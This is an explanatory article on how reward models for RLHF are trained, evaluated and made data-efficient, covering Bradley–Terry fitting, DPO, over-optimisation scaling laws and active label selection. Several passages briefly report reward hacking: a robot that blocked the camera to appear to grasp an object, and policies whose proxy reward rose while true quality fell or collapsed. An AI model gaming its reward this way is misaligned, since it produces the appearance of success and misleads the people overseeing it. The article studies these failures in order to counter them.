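# Learning reward models from limited, indirect or imitation-based human feedback

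## What is a reward model, and what does training one normally require?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer to a question or two seconds of a simulated robot's movement. A higher score should mean that people like the behaviour better. Developers use the scores to train the system towards higher-scoring behaviour, or to pick the best of several answers. To build a reward model for a language model, they usually show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the scores to tens of thousands of these comparisons. Building a reward model this way and then training the system with it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People are paid to make the comparisons, so many researchers look for ways to use fewer of them, or to use evidence that is easier to get, such as other models'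 judgments, public votes, clicks and examples of good work.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, called the policy, assigns probabilities to actions or responses. The training algorithm samples attempts from the policy, gives each one a numerical score, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes a short program can compute the score, for example by reading the points in a game, checking the answer to a sum, or running tests on code. No such check exists for open-ended output, such as advice or an essay, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends a learned reward there.

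*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. Yet anyone can tell a scrambled egg from a mess. So the team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, had people watch pairs of clips one or two seconds long and pick the better one, fitted a reward function to the choices, and trained the policy on that function while more comparisons came in. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), compares this with a reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing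 by hand, which multiplies a term for backward roll by a weighted sum of height and other quantities. That formula also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

Others had already learned rewards from preferences on smaller problems. The 2017 work showed that the approach could scale, but it also revealed a lasting weakness, which is that the learned reward captured what looked right to the person watching. A robot that should have grasped an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

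### From comparisons to scores

People are more consistent when they compare two things than when they score each one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly for this reason. In their simulated robotics tasks, a reward fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to exact scores, but on Atari games neither was consistently better. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The label is only relative, so both answers may be wrong, with the chosen one less wrong than the other.

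To turn choices into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the chance of preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

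loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, when the person picks A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, when the person picks B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. Each label pushes the chosen option's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given the other option, so here a vote for B has nearly three times the effect of a vote for A. This helps correct the model's mistakes, but when the model is already right, a careless label for the wrong option shifts the scores more than a careful label for the right one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless labels by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

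The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73% probability as any other pair one point apart. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predictions, so a single score has meaning only relative to a chosen zero point.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the logistic shape by assuming that a person perceives each option's true reward plus random noise, drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever option comes out higher. This requires a single true reward to exist. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, lists ways people violate this assumption: their preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and have several dimensions that the model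 reduces to one number. The logistic curve can still fit well in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the share of correct predictions at each score difference closely followed the curve for reward models trained on judgments of helpfulness. Models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly underconfident.

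### What goes into training one

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains a model to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of the desired behaviour, such as an expert's answer to a prompt. It uses no reward and only raises the probability of each demonstrated answer. Developers then copy the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the copy on comparisons between pairs of responses that the SFT model produced. This is the standard form, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes generative reward models, which write out a judgment in words.

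The number of comparisons depends heavily on the task. Christiano and colleagues used 700 for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games. Language tasks take more. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports 60,000 labels for summarisation alone. Bai and colleagues gathered roughly 160,000 comparisons for a general assistant from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn.

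The comparisons also become outdated. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those that people judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In the game of Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't learn to score, which led to very long rallies. Bai and colleagues addressed the problem by updating their models about once a week with fresh comparisons. Lambert names the need for data from the current model and the cost of collection as the two main difficulties with preference data today, and observes that many new teams skip human data and use labels from AI models or somebody else's reward model.

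### Putting the score to use

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N sampling, involves no further training. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Each answer therefore takes N times as much computation.

Best-of-N changes which responses the user is likely to see, and researchers measure the size of this change by KL divergence. For each response drawn from the new policy, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, then average the results. For best-of-N, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the original policy even when N is very large.

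Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that a single sample is already good. Left alone, it will keep going for as long as the score rises. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy),

usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The number β sets how much a given departure costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. It is less clear that the penalty protects quality in any special way. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues it had the same effect as stopping the training early, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Either way the aim is to avoid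 over-optimisation, where a policy pushed too far towards an imperfect reward model stops improving or gets worse.

The penalised problem has an exact solution. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting policy gives to response y on prompt x. The best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 2 and starting probability 10%, and a mediocre one with reward 1 and probability 90%. With β = 1 the good answer rises to 23%. With β = 0.5 it reaches 45%, and with β = 0.1 it takes over almost entirely, at 99.96%.

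For real language models nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the policy and of its starting point:

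loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on this loss, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The trained policy still defines an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), which is higher for responses that training has made more likely. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. It needs less computation and engineering effort, but the same labelled comparisons. Zhong and colleagues report that the implicit reward is generally worse at scoring responses than an explicit reward model.

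### How to tell whether a reward model is good

The easiest test to run is held-out accuracy. Developers set aside some of the comparisons, train on the rest, and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the person chose. Guessing gives 50%, and even the best possible model would score below 100% because people disagree about which response is better.

How much labellers disagree varies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on a sample of some 320 comparisons. The choices of their largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did. Careful instruction improves agreement.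 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a summarisation project that kept in close touch with its labellers, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time.

The rate at which labellers agree implies a ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose each labeller has the same chance p of giving the majority answer on every comparison. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 72.6% when p is about 84%. A reward model that always predicted the majority answer would therefore score 84% against a single person's labels. If some comparisons are harder than others, the ceiling is lower, though never below the agreement rate. A held-out accuracy of 75% may therefore be close to the best possible. The 63% figure is harder to convert into a ceiling because it compares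 two groups who may have wanted different things, and more labels from the crowdworkers would not have closed that gap. OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project had the same problem. Its labellers preferred sentences copied from the source, and the models learned to copy.

Public benchmarks avoid the disagreement by using questions with defensible right answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) requires the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. The highest-scoring model in the paper's ranking averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding a given letter.

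The most important test of a reward model, and the most demanding, is to train a policy on it and see how good the policy is. The results often differ from what the reward model's accuracy would suggest, a discrepancy that *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap". When Malik and colleagues measured this gap, benchmark scores across 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 answers, but the link was much weaker with PPO. Among the 17 reward models they used to train policies with PPO, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to about equally good policies, while some of the top scorers hardly helped. Those top scorers were trained from a different base model than the policy. Using different prompts for the reward model and for PPO did similar harm.

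The effect of a reward model's error also depends on which response it scores wrongly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how reinforcement learning moves probability between responses. The change in a response's probability depends on how far its score is above or below the current average, multiplied by how likely the response already is. A wrong score therefore has almost no effect if the policy almost never produces that response. A high score for a bad response is harmful, but a score that is too low for a common, mediocre response can speed up learning, because that response would otherwise gain probability before the rare excellent one does. Accuracy counts all of these errors equally. The proofs cover a simplified kind of policy with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, measures that weighted errors by their harm usually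 predicted the final policy better than accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted it poorly.

*R-Align* (2026) describes a starker case, in which two generative reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, but the policy trained on one kept improving while the policy trained on the other collapsed, even though its reward rose throughout. A claim that a method saves labels is therefore much stronger when it is based on the final policy's performance rather than on the reward model's accuracy alone.

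### Ways of running short

Sometimes the labels are the right kind but there are too few of them. A project might have a few hundred comparisons by specialists, for example, where a large laboratory would have a hundred thousand by crowdworkers. A reward model trained on so few labels fits them but makes errors on other responses, and each wrong label has more effect.

A different shortage arises when there are plenty of indirect signals but nobody has compared the responses with the intended purpose in mind. Another model can judge the responses, website visitors can vote on them, and users can copy one answer and abandon another. But people may click on a response because of its catchy opening line. A million clicks would then measure the appeal of that line more precisely, but would be no better at showing what people would say about the response on reflection.

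In other settings there are only demonstrations. A collection of excellent legal briefs, for example, contains no bad briefs to compare them with, so the Bradley–Terry loss can't be used. SFT can imitate the briefs directly, but learning a reward from them requires a further assumption. Zeng and colleagues show that the optimal-policy formula can supply it. They assume that the expert chooses according to this formula, then look for the reward under which the expert's choices were likely. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

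Comparing remedies for these shortages with human labels would take far more human judgments than the remedies are supposed to save, because a researcher would have to test each method with, for example, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labels and then have people judge every resulting policy. Many experiments therefore replace the people with a gold reward model, a large fixed reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then get the "true" score of any response without asking a person.

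Results from simulated labels may overstate how well human labels would work. Their gold model always marked the response it scored higher as better, so its labels contained none of the disagreement found among people, and another neural network may be easier to imitate than a person. Christiano and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference, having run the same tasks with human labels and with simulated labels based on the true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

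## How many comparisons does a reward model need?

The number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on how hard developers intend to optimise a policy against it. In language-model experiments where a gold reward model labelled the comparisons, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Above that, each tenfold increase in data improved quality by a similar or slightly smaller amount. These figures are for passive collection, where nobody chooses the pairs based on what the reward model still has to learn.

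### True reward rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of their small reward models and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

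One of their prompts was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. The reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses and a remark about tornadoes highest among 100. Its top score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score of the chosen response fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic. For example, the reward model's top choice among 30,000 responses was a pothole, which the gold model also scored well. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

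Two short formulas fit those averages. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The number α describes how fast true quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

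Random error alone would not make the curve turn down. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average in true reward. The gain is smaller than the score indicates, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. The curve turns down only if the errors get worse on unfamiliar responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

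Over-optimisation also occurs when training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates.

### The first few thousand labels

A reward model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Gao and colleagues got a loss of 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, reward models of every size they tried were close to guessing, and best-of-1,000 sampling with these models barely improved the gold score.

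One possible explanation was that the small datasets allowed too few training steps. To test this, the team trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. The loss was 0.684 and the gold score did not change. With 8,000 different comparisons and the same number of steps, the loss fell to 0.655 and the gold score rose substantially. The reward models therefore needed more information rather than more training steps.

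The 2,000-comparison threshold in that experiment is not a general minimum, since Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots learned from 700. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did not need far fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, but they mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

For human labels, most of the evidence concerns held-out accuracy. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to reward models trained on their helpfulness comparisons, with P for the number of parameters and D for the number of comparisons:

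accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000).

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point to accuracy. A reward model with 100 billion parameters would be right 72% of the time after 80,000 comparisons and about 68% of the time after 5,000. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, reports a larger gain of 1.8% for each doubling of the comparisons, and a gain of 0.4% for each doubling of the reward model's size.

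These rates don't carry over well from one dataset to another. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites one estimate of a 1.1% gain per doubling up to 65,000 comparisons, and another project whose accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million. In its own tests, on four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons, the benefit of more data depended on the dataset. More comparisons often didn't improve scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark that covers tasks outside the training data, and sometimes lowered them. Adding comparisons of the same kind seems to help a reward model learn the preferences in that data, which is only useful if they are the preferences one wants.

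### A law for the gain from M comparisons

Accuracy leaves open how much better a policy becomes. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data as well, and found that more of it gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but α and β did not follow a clean pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain in true reward over the starting policy grows roughly in proportion to

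√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. When comparisons are scarce, a larger divergence budget brings no further gain, and when the divergence budget is tight, more comparisons bring none.

The law comes from a simplified picture of the task. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The starting policy picks among the relevant responses without regard to reward, so it earns the average. Someone labels M pairs, and a new policy may use those labels in any way it likes. Its gain can't exceed

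σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the divergence budget, it uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be a positive number t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the average. Under the old policy that excess follows a bell curve, so the logarithm comes to t²σ²/2 at most. The inequality then reads

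t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives an upper bound on the gain for every t. The bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those does no better than average in expectation. All of the gain must come from compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even if the labels identified the best of them, the gain would be no more than the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve, which grows very slowly. The largest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 only about 3.9. The same steps as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, bound this maximum by σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

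This argument doesn't depend on how one trains the reward model, so within this simplified picture no algorithm could beat the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the ceiling. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which is 774 responses when M = 300,000. The labels then give a complete ranking of these responses, and the policy can draw a few relevant ones at random, as many as the divergence budget permits, and choose the highest-ranked. The gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking the responses by their share of wins works nearly as well, because the errors average out.

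### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each, making 300 pairs per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They tested each reward model with best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

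For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M fit these peaks with an R² of 0.992 across ten dataset sizes. A line in log M did almost as well, at 0.990, while lines in √M and M did much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. The difference between √log M and log M was clearer for the two larger reward models. With noise-free labels, √log M predicted their results significantly better than log M did, with an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

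The pattern also held when the team replaced best-of-N with the optimal-policy formula for KL-penalised training, applied to the same sampled responses. It held with noisy labels too, which were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model and disagreed with the noise-free labels a third of the time. R² values were then between 0.947 and 0.963, though log M now fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model.

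The exact shape matters less than the slowness. With natural logarithms, the law gives these values:

| Comparisons (M) | log M | √log M | Labels added | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.40 | 2.53 | – | – |
| 6,000 | 8.70 | 2.95 | 5,400 | 41% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 3.32 | 54,000 | 36% |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 | 240,000 | 23% |

The first 2% of the labels thus produce 41% of the improvement between the smallest and the largest dataset, and the last 80% produce less than a quarter of it. If quality had followed log M, the first share would be 37%, and the conclusion would be much the same. The next label improves quality about 700 times as much at 600 comparisons as at 300,000. A team with a few hundred labels therefore has a strong reason to collect more, while a team with 100,000 may do better to spend its money on something other than more labels of the same kind.

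However, some of the improvement early in the curve may come from more varied prompts and longer training. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. It also trained each reward model in one pass with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. A project that spread 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might start with a better reward model and then gain less from its next few thousand labels than the table suggests.

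### How hard to optimise

The law also implies that the divergence budget should be close to log(pM). A much smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a much larger one risks over-optimisation. Best-of-N sampling has a divergence of about log N − 1, so N should grow in proportion to M. A developer with 600 comparisons should sample a hundredth as many candidates per prompt as one with 60,000. The change in KL divergence is much smaller, because each tenfold increase in data raises the budget by only about 2.3 nats.

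Developers can use this to adjust the budget as data grow, but not to decide how large it should be, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The experiments don't establish the right size either, because even N = 8,192 corresponds to a divergence of only 8.0, well short of log M for the larger datasets. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak using the gold score, which a developer with human labellers can't see without paying for more judgments. Stopping at the wrong point would give a smaller gain than the law describes.

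Collecting labels in rounds can extend the limit. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula that the final gold score rises by βd log k if a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good at the start of its stage as the first model was at the start of training, so each round needs enough new labels.

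The evidence for the law has several limits. All the labels came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work. The theory also assumes that rewards follow a bell-shaped distribution. The law fitted even though gold scores for four sample prompts were somewhat lopsided, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, but a task where rare responses are vastly better than the rest could behave differently. The proof also requires pairs to be chosen without knowledge of their rewards, so it does not cover adaptive choice of comparisons.

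### Why thin data mislead a policy

How the comparisons are spread matters as well as how many there are. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a policy can fail at any dataset size if too few labels cover the differences that matter to its choices. They study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and fit the reward model in the usual way, by choosing the weights that make the observed labels most likely. With more data, this estimate becomes accurate for the kinds of difference that the comparisons tested, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring response may still do badly.

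Their counterexample has four possible responses, which one can picture as answers that are long or short and that do or don't cite a source. Length costs 1 point and a source adds 0.1. The true rewards are then:

- long with a source: −0.9
- long without a source: −1
- short without a source: 0
- short with a source: 0.1

Suppose that all the comparisons but one are between the two long answers. These comparisons measure the value of a source precisely but provide no information about length. The remaining comparison is between the long answer without a source and the short answer without one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller has a 27% chance of picking the long answer. If so, the fitted reward model assigns a positive value to length, and the policy chooses a long answer and loses at least 1 point. More comparisons between the two long answers would not correct this mistake,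 and Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 however large the dataset becomes.

The remedy they analyse is pessimism, which judges each response by the low end of its plausible range of rewards. The reward model's estimate stays the same, but the policy subtracts a margin that is large where there are few comparisons. In the example, only one label supports the high score of the long answers, so their margin is large and the policy avoids them. A short answer with a source has a small margin because thousands of labels bear on the value of a source. With pessimism, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy improved with more data and the ordinary policy did not.

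The guarantee holds only if the comparisons cover the features of the responses that a good policy would give. Pessimism can keep a policy from choosing responses whose quality is uncertain, but it can't reveal which of those responses are excellent. The exact margin is also impractical to compute for neural networks, so developers need approximations. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as one of these, since it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data.

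More direct approximations have worked on language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, and the size of its error serves as the margin. This method needs prompts and sampled responses but no human labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N sampling with a plain reward model peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the margin, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. Much of the benefit came from avoiding unusual responses, since ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary response gave 80.3% at N = 512. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model gave 22.1% correct, compared with 11.0% for the reward model with the margin and 1.7% for the reward model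 alone.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. After training the model as usual, they repeatedly use best-of-N sampling to find the responses it scores highest, then lower those scores relative to the scores of ordinary responses, as far as the human comparisons allow. On a summarisation task, this raised the share of best-of-N summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%, using the same comparisons. Their theoretical guarantee, too, covers only policies whose responses resemble the data.

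### Getting more from each comparison

The number of comparisons a reward model needs also depends on what each one records. A plain label shows which response was preferred, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds information about strength, which its best version takes from agreement between labellers. On RewardBench 2, this version scored 3 percentage points higher than standard Bradley–Terry training and matched the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement takes more than one judgment per pair, so using fewer pairs may not reduce the total number of judgments.

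How developers construct the pairs also matters. A common method is to sample N responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N has two opposite effects. The winner beats the other response by a wider margin, which makes each comparison more informative. But the winners all come from the top of the quality range, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses and connect responses across the range less well. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main expense. Their analysis counts each choice of a winner as one label regardless of N, although a person takes longer to find the best of sixteen answers than the better of two.

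## Which comparisons are most worth labelling?

The most useful comparison to label is one whose outcome the reward model can't yet predict but could learn to. Active selection tries to find such comparisons before labelling. It estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each candidate pair, gets a label for the pair expected to improve the model most, updates the model and repeats. This is attractive because, under the square-root-log law, extra comparisons soon add little unless they are chosen for how much they would improve the model.

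The evidence conflicts on whether actively choosing which comparisons to label helps. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched ordinary training with a tenth of the labels, partly through active selection. In other experiments, choosing pairs by uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random, or worked worse. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how the researchers used the labels afterwards.

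### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

A reward model may give each of two responses a 50% chance of being preferred because they are equally good, or because its training data contained nothing similar. A label is worth much only in the second case, since in the first people would split evenly however many were asked. A single model's prediction doesn't distinguish the two cases, so researchers often train an ensemble, which is a set of reward models that start from different random weights and learn from the same labels.

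Suppose half the ensemble gives response A a 90% chance of winning and the other half gives it 10%. A label will show which half is closer to the truth. If every member predicts 50%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the ensemble would learn almost nothing from a label. The variance of the predictions distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.16 when the members disagree and 0 when they agree. Another common measure, information gain, is the entropy (unpredictability) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. A 50% prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90% or 10% prediction has 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits when the members disagree and 0 when they agree.

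Christiano and colleagues already used ensemble disagreement to choose video clips for labelling in 2017. This is harder with language models because an ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of compute.

### Choosing pairs while the policy learns

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Their algorithm repeats one cycle:

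1. Take 64 new prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. For each pair, compute the chance that one response beats the other under each of 100 reward models.
3. For each prompt, ask about the pair whose predicted chance varies most across the 100.
4. Update the reward models on the 64 choices.
5. Update the policy using the new reward estimates.

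The 100 reward models share one large network, and each adds its own small network on top, called a head. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each head is the sum of a trainable part and a part whose random starting weights stay fixed. Where there are labels, training adjusts the first part to compensate for the second, and the heads' outputs converge. Elsewhere, the random parts keep the outputs different, so disagreement between heads indicates uncertainty due to lack of data. A network that can express this kind of uncertainty is called an epistemic neural network. One additional head gives the single score used to train the policy.

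One prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label could only reveal a preference about wording. Labelling the pair with the most variance, "positive" and "Neutral.", would show which reading people consider correct.

To update the policy, the algorithm gives response Y, when paired with response Y′, the signal

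P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε.

A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so each pair gives two signals. If the reward model gives the better response an 80% chance of winning, the signals are +0.3 and −0.3 before adding ε, a small positive number called the "affirmative nudge". With ε = 0.01, they become +0.31 and −0.29.

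Without the nudge, the win rate rose and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but produced worse policies than the nudge did. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why such a small change is enough. One plausible reason is that making a response less likely shifts probability to other responses, including bad ones that nobody has judged, and the nudge makes training favour, on balance, responses that the policy already gives.

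### Where the tenfold saving comes from

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full algorithm reached the same win rate against the starting model as offline training did with 200,000. Offline training collects every label on the starting model's responses, then fits the reward model, then trains the policy. The team also tested two intermediate versions. Periodic training starts again from scratch every 25,600 choices, with new responses from the latest policy. Online training updates both models after every 64 choices, as the full algorithm does, but picks two of the 16 responses at random for comparison.

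Both versions did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by uncertainty brought a further large improvement. Asghari and colleagues quantify only the combined saving, so the tenfold figure is not the benefit of selection alone. Comparing online training with the full algorithm isolates the effect of selection fairly well, because both update the policy in the same way. Comparing offline with online training isolates the effect of fresher labels less well. The online version has the nudge, and it trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, including responses to prompts without new labels, while the offline version trains on random pairs. Some of the gain from online training may therefore come from using the reward model more heavily rather than from fresher labels.

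The paper's abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold saving, which is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curves suggests that a million choices with the full algorithm would match a billion choices offline. No experiment used more than 200,000 choices, so this extends the offline curve 5,000-fold. The projection is also sensitive to the fit. Going from a tenfold to a 1,000-fold saving implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the full algorithm as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.9, the saving at a million choices would be about 340-fold.

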